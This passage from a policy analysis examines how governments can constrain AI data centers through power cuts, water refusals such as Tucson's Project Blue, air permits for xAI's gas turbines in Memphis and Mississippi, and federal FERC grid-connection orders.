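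Doing this with emergency cuts would be much harder. Suppose Texas wanted to stop a federal agency from using an AI model that runs in a Texas data center. The blackout rule allows a cut only when ERCOT is disconnecting customers because supply is short. ERCOT publishes figures on demand and reserves throughout the day, so a company could quickly show that an emergency was false. A real emergency would give the state a lawful reason to cut power, but only until supply recovered.

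Texas courts would probably give the state some leeway in a real crisis. In *Public Utility Commission of Texas v. Luminant* (2024), the state supreme court upheld the commission's emergency price orders from the 2021 storm. The same court held in *CPS Energy v. ERCOT* (2023) that ERCOT has sovereign immunity and that the commission has exclusive jurisdiction over complaints against it, so a wrongful disconnection might last for some time before a judge ended it. But neither decision lets ERCOT disconnect a customer for reasons unrelated to electricity.

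Federal law would also be an obstacle. In *United States v. Washington* (2022), the US Supreme Court struck down a state law that treated federal contractors worse than other employers, and a power cut aimed at federal work would be open to the same challenge. The Secretary of Energy can also order electricity to be generated and delivered in an emergency, and that power extends to ERCOT. In January 2026, the Department of Energy used this power to let ERCOT call on data centers' backup generators during a winter storm.

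The rules on voltage disturbances would be easier to misuse, because ERCOT decides whether a site poses an imminent risk and whether its owner has fixed the problem. But ERCOT would still need a plausible technical case against that site. If it disconnected one company and left others running with the same equipment, the disconnected company would have good evidence that the technical case was a pretext.

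A state that openly wanted broader control would do better to change the law. The Texas legislature meets in January 2027, and the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2026) expects the PUC to ask it for more authority over data centers. Legislators could require new customers to accept other grounds for disconnection before they connect. This would be easier to defend than a new rule for existing sites because developers would know the terms before building. It would still have to survive a constitutional challenge. Developers who disliked the condition could build their own power plants or choose another state, and data centers already connected would keep their current terms.

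## Tucson's refusal to supply water to Project Blue

Cities have little say over the electric grid, but many own the local water utility. In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, refused to supply water to Project Blue, a large data center planned just outside the city. The developer changed the cooling system, obtained groundwater and started building anyway.

### What the developer offered

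Beale Infrastructure planned Project Blue as up to 10 data centers on 290 acres of county-owned land near the Pima County Fairgrounds. It kept the future operator secret, but the Arizona Daily Star reported that county memos from 2023 named Amazon Web Services. In June 2025 the county's supervisors voted 3-2 to sell the site, which an appraiser had valued at $20.8 million, according to AZPM's *Pima County approves $3.6 billion data center project near fairgrounds* (2025). The sale depended on Tucson annexing the land, which would have made the project a city water customer.

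Beale was also considering a second site inside the city. The City of Tucson's *Project Blue* (2025), a fact sheet from July, gives these estimates:

| | Main site, first phase | Main site, fully built | Second site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | 250–350 MW | 400–600 MW | 500–700 MW |
| Reclaimed water per year | 440 acre-feet | 870 acre-feet | 1,040 acre-feet |

An acre-foot is about 326,000 gallons, or 1.23 million liters. The two sites together would have used about 6% of the city's reclaimed water supply. Reclaimed water here means treated wastewater and cleaned-up groundwater that the city does not use for drinking.

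For up to two years, the main site would have used drinking water for cooling while Beale finished an 18-mile pipeline for reclaimed water. Beale would have spent about $100 million on the pipeline and a facility to recharge the aquifer, then given both to the city. Beale also promised to be "water positive", which meant replacing more water than it used. It could do that by funding conservation or new supplies, or by paying the city an estimated $750 per acre-foot. For the first phase, the payment would have been about $330,000 a year, a trivial amount for a $3.6 billion project.

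The draft agreement gave Tucson unusually strong powers over the data center once it was running. According to the City of Tucson's *Project Blue* web page, the city could have capped the site's water use, charged penalties for exceeding the cap, and shut off the water if the owner failed to pay or to replace the water it used.

### Why the council said no

On August 6 the council voted unanimously to end negotiations and drop the annexation, after weeks of public anger over the project's secrecy, according to AZ Luminaria's *Tucson City Council rejects Project Blue amid intense community pressure* (2025). Council member Kevin Dahl objected to the project's effects on water, energy and air quality. He wrote in *Position on Project Blue* that he couldn't "buy the line 'water positive'" and that data centers did not belong in the Sonoran Desert. Outside critics doubted that the city could enforce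 Beale's promises.

Water use alone would have been a fairly weak reason to refuse. By the city's figures, both sites at full size would have used at most 1% of the water Tucson's utility controls, and most of that would not have been drinking water. The council was using its control over water to act on broader objections to data centers. It could do so because annexation is a political choice, and a city can decline to annex land without proving that a project would cause a water shortage.

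Some officials saw the weakness of this strategy at the time. Council member Nikki Lee, whose ward bordered the site, said ending the project "removes us from the process entirely", quoted in New Project Media's *Tucson, AZ ends USD 3.6bn AWS-linked Project Blue, plans new regulations*. Mayor Regina Romero warned that the state or federal government could let the project go ahead outside the city limits, according to Tucson Spotlight's *Tucson council blocks Amazon data center after public outcry*.

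The council also rushed through an ordinance on large water users that month, and in September 2026 it considered tightening the rules (Casanova (2026), in *Tucson is set to approve changes for large water users*). The ordinance governs Tucson's own water, so it does little to restrict a data center with its own wells.

### Trading water for electricity

Within days of the vote, Beale canceled the pipeline (Beale Infrastructure, 2025). In September it told the county that it would cool the site with air instead of water. The sale was conditional on annexation, but only Beale could waive that condition, and it did.

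Almost all the electricity a data center uses turns into heat. In evaporative cooling, water carries the heat to a tower, where some of the water evaporates and the rest returns cooler. This works especially well in dry air and can cool the water below the outside temperature. The tower's fans and pumps use little electricity, but the operator has to keep replacing the water that evaporates. Minerals also build up in the remaining water, so the operator regularly drains some of it into the sewer.

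In dry cooling, the coolant stays in sealed pipes, and fans blow outside air across radiators, as in a car. This can't cool the liquid below the temperature of the outside air, so on a 40°C afternoon in Tucson, many data centers would also need chillers, large refrigeration machines that use a lot of electricity. A "closed loop" doesn't necessarily save water, since some closed loops pass their heat to an evaporative tower, though Project Blue's will pass its heat to the air.

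Evaporating a liter of water absorbs about 0.67 kilowatt-hours (kWh) of heat, so removing 1 kWh takes about 1.5 liters. For a 100 MW site running at full power and cooled entirely by evaporation:

100,000 kW × 24 hours × 1.5 liters per kWh = 3.6 million liters a day

That is about 950,000 gallons a day, not counting the water drained to remove minerals. Project Blue's first design would have needed far less, 440 acre-feet a year for about 300 MW. That is 0.2 liters per kWh, which suggests the site would have evaporated water mainly in hot weather. Beale now expects the site to use 15,000 to 20,000 gallons a day, mostly in kitchens and bathrooms. If that estimate covers only the first phase, it comes to about 0.01 liters per kWh.

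| Design | Liters per kWh | Water for 100 MW, per day | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaporation only | 1.5 | 3.6 million liters | 1,070 acre-feet |
| Project Blue, first design | 0.2 | 480,000 liters | 140 acre-feet |
| Project Blue, air-cooled | 0.01 | 24,000 liters | 7 acre-feet |

Beale did not ask the utility for more power to run the new cooling system. It acknowledged that this would leave "less energy" for computing, according to the Arizona Daily Star. To see how much less, suppose that in the hottest hours evaporative cooling needs 1 MW of electricity for every 20 MW of server heat, and chillers need 1 MW for every 4 MW. These are round numbers, and they leave out lighting and electrical losses. With a 100 MW connection:

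- Evaporative cooling: 100 MW / 1.05 ≈ 95 MW for servers
- Dry cooling with chillers: 100 MW / 1.25 = 80 MW for servers

The dry-cooled site can run about 16% fewer servers in the hottest hour. The difference in electricity use is smaller over a whole year because the chillers can be turned off in cool weather, but the owner still has to keep the site's power use in that hour within its contract or slow the chips down. The loss is smaller with NVIDIA's current systems, which can use warmer coolant and so need chillers less often.

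If a site can get more electricity, its operator may prefer to keep all the servers and pay the larger bill. The extra electricity use then offsets some of the water savings, because many power plants also evaporate water.

Beale may also have lost its main customer because of the redesign. Three unnamed sources told the Arizona Daily Star that Amazon left because it could not accept air cooling, and that Beale was talking to Meta. County supervisor Matt Heinz later confirmed to KGUN 9, a Tucson television station, that Amazon had left, and said the city's refusal had helped bring about the new cooling plan. The link between the cooling plan and Amazon's exit rests on the unnamed sources, so it is less certain than the exit itself.

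### The electricity agreement

Beale still needed a contract with Tucson Electric Power (TEP), the local utility. The Arizona Corporation Commission, the state's utility regulator, approved it 4-1 on December 3, 2025. The contract covers a first phase of 286 MW, enough for about 57,000 to 114,000 of NVIDIA's current accelerators by the earlier conversion. It lasts 10 years, sets minimum monthly bills and phases in the load over 18 months. Beale's affiliate must pay for any new infrastructure that serves only the data center.

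Opponents wanted the commission to stop the project, but it had little discretion to do so. The Arizona Corporation Commission's *ACC Approves TEP Energy Supply Agreement* (2025) quotes two commissioners on the utility's duty to serve every customer in its territory. One of them, Lea Márquez Peterson, said that if the commission had rejected the contract, TEP would have served the site at its existing rates for large customers, without the new protections. The dissenter, Rachel Walden, supported data centers but wanted a longer contract and tougher penalties for leaving early. Her concern was more serious because Beale had no named customer at the time.

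The city of Tucson and Arizona Attorney General Kris Mayes asked the commission to reconsider, arguing that it had not properly examined the effect on other customers' bills (Priest, in *Tucson and Mayes request hearing on Project Blue data center project*). The commission did not act within 20 days, which automatically denied the requests.

Mayes then appealed to a state court, arguing that the contract lets TEP and Beale set some electricity rates between themselves, although the state constitution gives that power to the commission alone. She asks the court to send the contract back so the commission can remove that provision, according to the Arizona Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Mayes Appeals Arizona Corporation Commission's Approval*. Even if she wins, the data center could probably still get its power under a revised contract.

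### Who controls the water

Tucson's freedom to refuse customers outside its limits gave it control only over its own pipes. Groundwater is the state's responsibility.

Arizona limits new pumping in places where people have drained aquifers fastest, called Active Management Areas, and Tucson is in one. The 1980 law that created them also protected people who were already pumping. Owners can sell some of these older rights separately from the land, and with the state's approval a buyer can pump from a new well elsewhere in the same area. (On reserved federal land, the federal government may have water rights of its own.)

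A company tied to Beale used this rule to get permits for two wells. The permits let it pump 96.5 acre-feet a year, more than four times the 17 to 22 acre-feet that Beale expects to need. The state checked that the company held valid rights and that the wells would not harm others nearby. According to the law firm Gammage & Burnham (2026), the state did not judge whether the data center was a good use of water. Arizona's requirement to prove a 100-year water supply didn't apply, because it covers housing subdivisions.

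Sharon Megdal, a water researcher at the University of Arizona, told KGUN 9 that a large water system would have been a better source than private wells, because it can plan for the whole region. Her criticism is fair, though the site will now use about a twentieth of the water that the first plan called for.

Discharge permits are another form of control. The first design would have sent cooling wastewater into the county sewer, so the site would have had to meet the limits in an industrial discharge permit to operate. The new cooling loop needs 1 to 3 million gallons to fill, and its equipment makers recommend replacing that water every 5 to 10 years. The site will produce hardly any cooling wastewater between replacements, so this control is now much weaker too.

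Water permits can also limit data centers in wetter states. In the counties around Charleston, South Carolina, large users of groundwater need a state permit. Google had permission to pump 500,000 gallons a day for its data center in Berkeley County, and in 2016 it asked to triple that. Conservation groups objected, as did a nearby town's water utility that used the same aquifer, and the dispute lasted more than two years. The permit limited Google's pumping but didn't stop the site from growing. The company could use other water, and in 2024 it announced another $1.3 billion of investment there.

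### What the refusal stopped

Tucson's refusal caused the most trouble during construction. In April 2026 Beale's contractor got a temporary meter from the city's utility and trucked water to the site to keep dust down. The city found out and revoked the meter. The county then cited the contractor for dust violations on two days in May and threatened fines of up to $10,000 a day, and Beale paused site work while the contractor looked for another water source, the Arizona Daily Star reported. In July a local recycling business that had been supplying water to the crews stopped after a public backlash (Cree, 2026, *Tucson business halts water sales to Project Blue contractor*).

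The project soon went ahead anyway. By December 2026 workers had drilled the wells, and Beale said it could finish the first phase by the end of 2028 (Kunichoff (2026), in *Project Blue aims for 2028 finish as data center proposals multiply*). The city's 2025 fact sheet had given 2027 as the earliest opening date for that phase. The refusal may explain part of the delay, but the city's web page had already listed a construction schedule running to 2029.

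The vote may have had a larger effect on the second site. That 500 to 700 MW site would have relied on the canceled pipeline and was inside the city, where Tucson also controls zoning. But Beale was still looking for an exact location, so it might never have built there even if the city had agreed to supply water.

In exchange, Tucson lost the powers that the draft agreement would have given it to cap the main site's water use, charge penalties and shut off its supply. Pima County recovered some control through a binding agreement that its supervisors approved 3-2 in December 2025. The agreement requires closed-loop cooling and an annual independent check that Beale matches all its electricity use with renewable energy. The county could negotiate those terms partly because it had not yet finished selling the land.

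Tucson's water is unlikely to give the city much influence over the rest of the campus, because the wells can supply far more than Beale expects to use. Electricity may be harder to get. County board chair Rex Scott says the power contract covers only the first of three phases, and Beale will need a new contract for each of the others (*Chair Scott's Statement Regarding Binding Memorandum of Agreement*, 2025).

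## xAI's gas turbines in Tennessee and Mississippi

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, is the best test case for how much state control a company avoids by building its own power plant. It makes the chatbot Grok and has belonged to Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, since early 2026. xAI has run data centers in Memphis, Tennessee, largely on gas turbines, which it placed first in the city and then just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. It started dozens of the turbines without air permits.

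### Memphis: turbines first, permit later

xAI says it built its first Memphis data center, Colossus 1, in 122 days in 2024, and doubled it to 200,000 accelerators in another 92. Using an empty factory saved time, but the local grid could supply only about 50 MW in the first months, and the first 100,000 chips needed around 150 MW. xAI made up the difference with gas turbines on trailers.

Tennessee's state government had little say over the grid connection. The city of Memphis owns the local electric utility, which buys its power from the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal corporation whose board has to approve very large customers. The board approved 150 MW for xAI in November 2024, months after the data center had started running.

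By April 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center, which represents opponents of the project, had counted 35 turbines with a combined capacity of about 420 MW in aerial photographs. Its thermal images showed 33 of them giving off heat, although the mayor of Memphis had said only 15 were running. The Shelby County Health Department, which issues air permits in Memphis, held that portable turbines needed no permit if they stayed for less than 364 days.

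On July 2, 2025, the department issued a permit for 15 turbines totaling 247 MW, too late to slow the data center. The permit made the plant cleaner by requiring xAI to fit the turbines with selective catalytic reduction, which removes most of the smog-forming nitrogen oxides from the exhaust, and to keep those emissions below 87 tons a year. Civil rights and environmental groups appealed to the local air pollution board, but this did not shut the turbines down. xAI still held the permit in May 2026, according to the NAACP's *Brief in Support of Plaintiffs’ Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026).

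### Southaven: a new regulator a mile away

xAI's second data center, Colossus 2, is also in Memphis, but its turbines are about a mile away in Mississippi. An xAI subsidiary, MZX Tech, bought the Southaven land in July 2025. On July 25 an xAI vice president told the Mississippi Department of Environmental Quality about the plan. Four days later the department replied in a two-paragraph letter that the turbines were exempt from permits, because each would stay on a trailer and leave within 12 months.

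The first three turbines were on the site by August 1. The count after that comes from emails and photographs in the NAACP's *Complaint* (2026) and its later filings:

| Date | Turbines on site | Capacity | Nitrogen oxides they could emit per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 18 | 400 MW | not given |
| December 2025 | 27 | 495 MW | 1,730 tons |
| April 2026 | 33 | not given | 2,510 tons |
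| Mid-May 2026 | 57 | not given | not given |

By the earlier conversion, 495 MW could run about 100,000 to 200,000 of NVIDIA's current accelerators.

On August 22, 2025, MZX Tech also applied for a permit for a different, permanent set of turbines. It received the permit, which allows 41 turbines with a capacity of about 1.2 GW, on March 11, 2026. This ordinary permit took less than seven months, compared with four days for the exemption.

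xAI relied on temporary turbines partly because it was waiting for the permit. But their number doubled after the permit arrived, presumably because the permanent turbines were not ready.

It is unclear whether xAI went to Mississippi because of its regulator. Shelby County, Tennessee, had also let xAI run turbines without permits, at least at first. But the county had just imposed strict limits after a public fight, and Mississippi gave xAI another year without such limits. The move also left Tennessee with very little control over the plant, though its residents breathe some of the exhaust. Tennessee can't regulate a plant in Mississippi. It could ask the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to act against pollution from a neighboring state, but EPA has taken xAI's side in court.

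### Did the turbines need permits?

Once EPA approves a state's plan for meeting federal air standards, the plan is enforceable as federal law. Mississippi's plan requires a permit before anyone starts building a new stationary source of pollution. A source that could emit 250 tons or more of nitrogen oxides a year also needs a stricter permit, which requires the best available pollution controls and modeling of the source's effect on local air. The 27 turbines could emit about seven times that amount.

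Mississippi's plan exempts "mobile sources" without defining them, and xAI and the state agency relied on that exemption. The NAACP responded by citing EPA's definition, which covers vehicles and "nonroad engines", such as portable generators on a building site. Engines already subject to EPA's emission standards for stationary equipment don't count as nonroad engines, and turbines as large as xAI's are subject to those standards. The smaller Southaven models are almost 100 feet long and weigh over 200,000 pounds. They stand on concrete pads, connected to gas and power lines.

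The NAACP also argued that the Clean Air Act has no exemption for temporary sources. Mississippi's plan lets regulators issue a permit for equipment that moves from site to site, which would make little sense if such equipment never needed one.

EPA revised its turbine standards in January 2026. It said in the new rule that it has historically treated even portable turbines as stationary sources, which contradicts xAI's reading. The rule also set looser emission standards for a new category of turbines that stay at a site for up to 24 months, but it did not exempt them from permits.

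The NAACP, represented by Earthjustice and the Southern Environmental Law Center, sued xAI and MZX Tech in federal court on April 14, 2026. On October 30 Chief Judge Debra Brown refused to dismiss the case and held that the turbines are not mobile sources under Mississippi's plan, according to Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026). She rejected xAI's main reason for not needing a permit but has not found that the company broke the law. Her decision interprets one state's plan and doesn't bind courts elsewhere, though other states' regulators will find it harder to grant the same exemption.

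### xAI's other defenses

xAI says it had Mississippi's written approval. State regulators still hold that the turbines needed no permit and have declined to take enforcement action, according to Bot Mutiny's *U.S. Moves to Block NAACP Suit Over xAI Grok Turbines* (2026). This makes xAI look less reckless, but it is a weak legal defense. The Clean Air Act lets private citizens sue over violations, partly so that they can act when a regulator won't.

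xAI says that the area officially meets the federal standards for ozone, nitrogen dioxide and fine particles, and that its monitoring and modeling show the turbines won't change that. The NAACP replies that recent ozone readings in the area have exceeded the standard. Both can be right, because an official designation can lag behind the readings. But the stricter permit is for big new sources in areas that meet the standards, so meeting them doesn't excuse xAI from getting one. xAI's evidence matters more to whether the judge should shut the turbines down than to whether they need the permit.

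The turbines had some pollution controls. In May 2026 the 14 smallest of the 33 had catalytic controls, and xAI's consultants had told the state that the larger ones used water injection, a less effective method. Comparing emissions with capacity shows how much the permits matter:

- 27 temporary turbines in Southaven: 1,730 tons / 495 MW ≈ 3.5 tons per MW
- 15 permitted turbines in Memphis: 87 tons / 247 MW ≈ 0.35 tons per MW

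The NAACP puts the permanent Southaven plant's emissions at almost 425 tons a year, so it should also emit about 0.35 tons per MW. These figures are upper limits, and actual emissions depend on how much each turbine runs.

xAI's lawyers also insist that the turbines are "truly temporary." They told an appeals court in October 2026 that a state order sets a retirement date for each turbine and that xAI had already removed nearly a dozen, according to Bot Mutiny's *xAI Tells Court Military Uses Grok for Targeting* (2026). But 18 turbines were on the site by the fall of 2025. If xAI had removed fewer than 12 a year later, several of the first 18 had probably outstayed even the 12 months that Mississippi allowed.

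Neighbors have filed a separate proposed class action over noise (Law360, *XAI, SpaceX Sued Over Data Center Plant's 'Intrusive' Noises*). xAI and SpaceX have asked the court to dismiss several of the claims, arguing that those claims rest on flawed legal theories.

### The federal government takes xAI's side

On June 15, 2026, the Justice Department asked to join the NAACP's case and have it dismissed, with a supporting declaration from the Pentagon (Greenberg Traurig, *DOJ Motion Raises Questions About Clean Air Act Citizen Suits*). Mississippi Governor Tate Reeves wrote to the court in support of xAI, citing about $20 billion of investment in the state (IBTimes UK, *Elon Musk's xAI Gets Trump DOJ Backing*). The department argued that nobody else could sue once Mississippi had told xAI it needed no permits (E&E News, *Trump DOJ wants to sideline citizens in pollution fights*). In July it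 added that EPA Administrator Lee Zeldin supported the motion (Kanu and Wittenberg 2026, *EPA joins DOJ’s legal defense of Musk’s xAI*), although the EPA had described portable turbines as stationary sources six months earlier.

Brown rejected the government's request in October. The government had already asked the Fifth Circuit, the region's federal appeals court, to pause the case, and on October 23 it asked Brown to declare that the lawsuit could not continue over its objection. A week later she ruled that citizen suits under the Clean Air Act are constitutional because the plaintiffs sue on their own behalf and don't exercise executive power. The Fifth Circuit could still disagree.

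The NAACP wants the judge to shut the turbines down until they have permits. xAI told the Fifth Circuit that Grok "would effectively cease to function" if the judge did so, and that the US military relies on Grok for targeting. It also said that the Southaven plant supports other companies' models, including Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. xAI has a strong incentive to exaggerate, but its account implies that it could not quickly replace the turbines' power with electricity from the grid.

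The fines matter much less. The maximum is $124,426 per day of violation, or about $45 million a year if the court counts one violation a day. Based on the round figures used earlier for Ohio, a 495 MW data center costs over $4 billion a year to own and run, so the maximum fine would add about 1% to that cost.

This is the clearest case so far of an environmental law threatening AI that the federal executive uses. But residents brought the lawsuit, while the state government supported the company. A state that wanted to stop such a plant would be in a stronger position than the NAACP, because its agency could have refused the exemption in July 2025 and made xAI wait for its permit or for grid power. The state would still need a reason based on air pollution, and an objection to how the military uses Grok would not qualify.

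### What on-site power avoids

| Control | What happens when a site makes its own power |
|---|---|
| Waiting for a grid connection | The site can open without one |
| Minimum charges and collateral | These don't apply to power the site makes itself |
| Emergency cuts in grid supply | They stop little computing if the turbines can carry the whole site |
| Air permits | They become the main control, since the turbines run all the time |
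| Gas supply | The site now depends on a pipeline; FERC approves interstate pipelines, and states regulate local gas utilities |
| Zoning and noise rules | They still apply, and a power plant makes them harder to satisfy |
| Water | The site still needs cooling, and some turbines also need purified water to limit emissions |
| Backup from the grid | The utility and its regulator still set the terms if the site wants it |

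Air permits could give a state more control over a data center than grid connections do. An emergency power cut in Texas ends when supply recovers, but a court or agency can keep unpermitted turbines off until the owner gets a permit. A site with no grid connection would have only batteries and diesel generators, which need their own air permits, as backup. Colossus 1 appears less exposed to a turbine shutdown than Colossus 2 because it also has a large grid supply.

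### Turbines are scarce

Developers who want to copy xAI need gas turbines, which can take years to get. GE Vernova, one of the three main makers of large gas turbines, had about 80 GW of orders and reservations at the end of 2025 and planned to make about 20 GW a year from mid-2026. At that rate, a new customer would wait about four years, roughly as long as for a grid connection in AEP's part of Ohio. Smaller turbines arrive sooner, but they convert less than 40% of the gas's energy into electricity, compared with about 60% for a large modern plant that reuses its exhaust heat.

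Gas plants have also become more expensive. John Ketchum, head of the power company NextEra, said in 2025 that a gas plant his company had built for $785 per kilowatt in 2022 would now cost about $2,400 per kilowatt. At that price, 495 MW of permanent capacity would cost about $1.2 billion. A data center of that size would cost about $20 billion, including chips, by the earlier round figures, so a rich company can afford the plant if it can get the turbines.

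In 2026, most on-site power for data centers was still only planned. The 2 GW running by mid-2026 was 2.2% of the announced total in the database cited by Lawson and colleagues. That implies about 90 GW of announced projects, more than four years of GE Vernova's entire output. xAI's 247 MW in Memphis and 495 MW in Southaven would make up over a third of the 2 GW, if the database counts temporary turbines. So xAI alone, helped by two lenient regulators, may account for much of the evidence that a large AI data center can run without the grid.

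## The federal attempt to set grid connection rules

Most developers cannot copy xAI, so they still need the grid. In October 2025 the Trump administration asked the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) to take over part of the process for connecting them. Over the next year FERC claimed control over how utilities and grid operators study very large customers, but it left retail service to the states. It also rejected most of a plan from PJM, the mid-Atlantic and Midwest grid operator, partly because the plan intruded on state authority.

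### The Energy Secretary's proposal

Energy Secretary Chris Wright sent FERC a proposed national rule on October 23, 2025, and asked for final action by April 30, 2026. He used section 403 of the Department of Energy Organization Act, which lets the secretary propose rules and set a deadline but leaves the decision to FERC. In 2018, FERC unanimously rejected an earlier secretary's proposal to support coal and nuclear plants.

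The proposal applied to customers of 20 MW or more that connect directly to interstate transmission lines, according to the law firm White & Case. These customers would have followed standard procedures, paid deposits, faced penalties if they withdrew, and paid the full cost of the grid upgrades they made necessary. Those that agreed to cut their electricity use when supply was short would have had their connection requests studied faster.

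Wright based his legal theory on an analogy with power plants. FERC standardized the connection of large power plants in 2003, reasoning that connecting to a transmission line is part of transmission service. State regulators challenged that rule, and a federal appeals court upheld it in 2007. Wright argued that a large customer's connection to the same lines is also part of transmission service. Under his proposal, states would have kept their authority over retail sales, power plant siting and local distribution lines.

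State regulators objected that data centers connect to the grid to buy electricity at retail, which states regulate, whereas power plants connect to sell it at wholesale. A national procedure could also have displaced parts of the large-load tariffs that Ohio, Virginia and other states had just written, such as their deposit rules.

Precedent favored the states. FERC had regulated the connections of power plants and wholesale customers, but Wright acknowledged in his proposal that it had not done so for retail customers. Since *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), courts no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute, so FERC would have had to persuade judges that its new reading was the best one.

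The proposal drew more than 3,500 pages of comments, according to the Troutman Energy Report, a law firm's blog. On April 16, two weeks before Wright's deadline, FERC agreed that reform was urgent but did not adopt the rule.

### Data centers beside power plants

FERC had already been working on the narrower question of how to treat a data center that connects on a power plant's side of the grid connection. The industry calls this co-location. In its *Order On Show Cause Proceeding* (2025), issued on December 18, FERC ruled that PJM's tariff (its federally approved prices and rules) was unjust because it did not make clear what such a site had to do or pay.

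FERC required PJM to offer three new transmission services alongside the existing one. Suppose a 300 MW data center sits beside a plant that supplies it with 250 MW:

| Service | What the site can draw from the grid | If the plant breaks down |
|---|---|---|
| Full network service | Up to 300 MW | The grid supplies all 300 MW |
| Interim service | Up to 300 MW when the grid can spare it, until upgrades for full service are finished | PJM can limit the supply |
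| Firm contract demand | A reserved amount, here 50 MW | The site must run on 50 MW or use backup |
| Non-firm contract demand | An agreed amount, but only when lines have room and there is no emergency | The site may get nothing from the grid |

Under either contract-demand service, the site needs equipment that automatically limits how much power it draws from the grid and a meter separate from the power plant's, according to the law firm BCLP. The non-firm service has no charge for generating capacity because PJM doesn't plan for that demand. FERC Commissioner David Rosner said that even a site that draws no energy from the grid must pay for the services it relies on, such as the ability to restart the grid after a blackout.

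At the rough Ohio price worked out earlier, $68,000 per MW per year, reserving transmission would cost $20.4 million a year for 300 MW and $3.4 million for 50 MW. The $17 million saved is less than 1% of what a 300 MW AI data center costs to own and run, by the round figures used earlier. The main attraction is probably speed, since a site that needs only 50 MW from the grid may not have to wait for new lines. But a breakdown at one power plant could then stop five-sixths of the site's computing.

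FERC also limited the use of on-site generation to avoid transmission charges. PJM's rules had let utilities subtract any amount of on-site generation from a customer's demand before calculating the charge, even though the customer might need the grid if its generators failed. In June 2026, FERC accepted a 50 MW limit that doesn't count backup power, according to the National Law Review.

The December order was fairly cautious on jurisdiction. FERC claimed authority over the power plant's connection and over any interstate transmission service used to supply the data center. According to the law firm Day Pitney, the order left states in charge of retail terms, power plant siting and retail franchises, which determine which companies may sell electricity to customers. Franchise law could block a deal completely, because in a state that gives one utility a monopoly, a plant owner generally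 cannot sell directly to the data center next door, whatever transmission service PJM offers.

### What FERC claimed in June 2026

On June 18, 2026, FERC turned to large customers that are not beside a power plant. FERC's *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026), addressed to PJM and its transmission owners, makes a narrower jurisdictional claim than Wright's:

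1. Congress gave FERC authority over interstate transmission.
2. That authority covers some transmission to retail customers as well as wholesale transmission.
3. A company cannot provide transmission service without first studying whether its lines can carry the new demand and what upgrades they need.
4. The cost of those upgrades goes into federal transmission rates, so the study directly affects those rates.
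5. FERC therefore has exclusive authority to ensure that the study process is fair.

For the second step, FERC relied on *New York v. FERC* (2002). Some states let customers buy electricity from one company and pay another to deliver it, which is called unbundled service. New York argued that delivery to a retail customer was a state matter, and the Supreme Court disagreed. But the Court also let FERC decline to regulate bundled service, in which one utility sells and delivers the electricity, and it did not decide whether FERC could regulate the transmission component.

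This gap matters because many data centers buy bundled service. FERC worked around it by regulating requests from the "eligible customer", which is usually the utility or another electricity supplier rather than the data center. When a utility asks for more transmission to serve a data center, FERC can regulate how PJM and the owner of the lines study the request.

The fourth step rests on *FERC v. Electric Power Supply Association* (2016), which concerned payments to customers who use less electricity when demand is high. The Supreme Court let FERC regulate those payments because they directly affect wholesale prices, but held that FERC may not regulate retail sales, however much they affect the wholesale market. FERC could fairly easily justify a rule about studying transmission under this decision, but a rule that a utility must accept a particular retail customer would probably count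 as regulating retail sales.

FERC said states would continue to regulate the specific terms of retail sales to large customers, which companies may make those sales, and the siting and construction of the customer's own project. It said it did not need to "comprehensively address" its authority over other parts of the process for now. So FERC did not claim general authority over retail customers' connections, but it did not rule out claiming more later. The order gives a data center no general federal right to connect. A data center can apply for transmission service itself only if state law or the utility offers it unbundled service.

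The order suggested defining a large load as a new commercial or industrial customer that connects at more than 69 kilovolts and has peak demand of at least 50 megawatts at one site. Under the order, studies should take about 60 to 90 days. FERC also protected existing agreements by requiring a reasonable transition period.

Faster studies would help developers, but they would not shorten the time it takes to build new lines. They would also have done little about AEP Ohio's two-year halt on new data center contracts, because the halt concerned retail service.

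### Who pays for the new lines

The June order could do more about costs that states cannot control. Under PJM's tariff, a company that requests new transmission service must pay for every upgrade its request makes necessary. But a data center usually appears as growth in an existing utility's demand. The utility puts the upgrades in its local plan, and all the transmission customers in its zone share the cost.

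If the new demand adds to the need for a large regional line, PJM divides half the cost by each zone's share of peak demand and half by a model of who uses the line. Customers in one state can therefore pay for lines that data centers in another state made necessary. Buckeye Power, which supplies Ohio's electric cooperatives, told FERC that about 10 GW of growth in Dominion's zone, driven largely by data centers, had led to roughly $12 billion of transmission investment across PJM.

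FERC told PJM to consider a standard contract committing the customer requesting service for a data center to cover the costs. Such a contract might protect the wholesale suppliers that Ohio's commission could not protect. But ratepayer advocates from five states complained that the order did not settle who pays for network upgrades, as Howland (2026) reported in *FERC fails to shield PJM consumers from data center transmission costs*.

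### Why FERC issued six orders

FERC sent separate orders to PJM and the five other grid operators it regulates, which cover New England, New York, California, much of the Midwest and much of the Great Plains. This authority does not extend to Texas's main grid operator. FERC had good practical and legal reasons to issue separate orders instead of the national rule Wright wanted.

The grid operators were at different stages. FERC had already approved special rules for large customers in the Southwest Power Pool (SPP), which runs the grid in much of the Great Plains. SPP requires the customer's supplier to arrange equipment that lets the transmission operator disconnect the site remotely. It also normally limits changes in demand to 20 MW per minute, so a 300 MW data center would need at least 15 minutes to go from zero to full power. A site that accepts interruptions can connect before the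 grid is ready for it and keep that arrangement for up to seven years.

Section 206 of the Federal Power Act also suits a case-by-case approach because it lets FERC find a particular tariff unjust and impose a replacement. FERC gave each operator 60 days to defend its tariff or suggest changes, and told PJM it would consider an extension of up to 90 days. An operator could also propose its own new rules.

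A national rule would have been easier to challenge in court because it would have covered the Southeast and much of the West, where a single utility often owns the transmission lines and sells bundled service, and where FERC's claim to authority over retail customers is weakest. FERC could avoid deciding how far its authority reaches in those regions by working through grid operators' tariffs. The drawback for the administration is that the six orders do not apply to utilities outside these grids, such as those serving Project Blue in Tucson and xAI in Memphis.

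Sorg and Paullin (2026) reported in *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules* that the orders fell short of what the administration wanted but put grid operators on a "short leash." FERC Commissioner David LaCerte said the agency would dictate solutions if the operators failed to act, according to Howland (2026) in *6 takeaways from FERC's data center interconnection decision*.

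### PJM's shortage and the governors' principles

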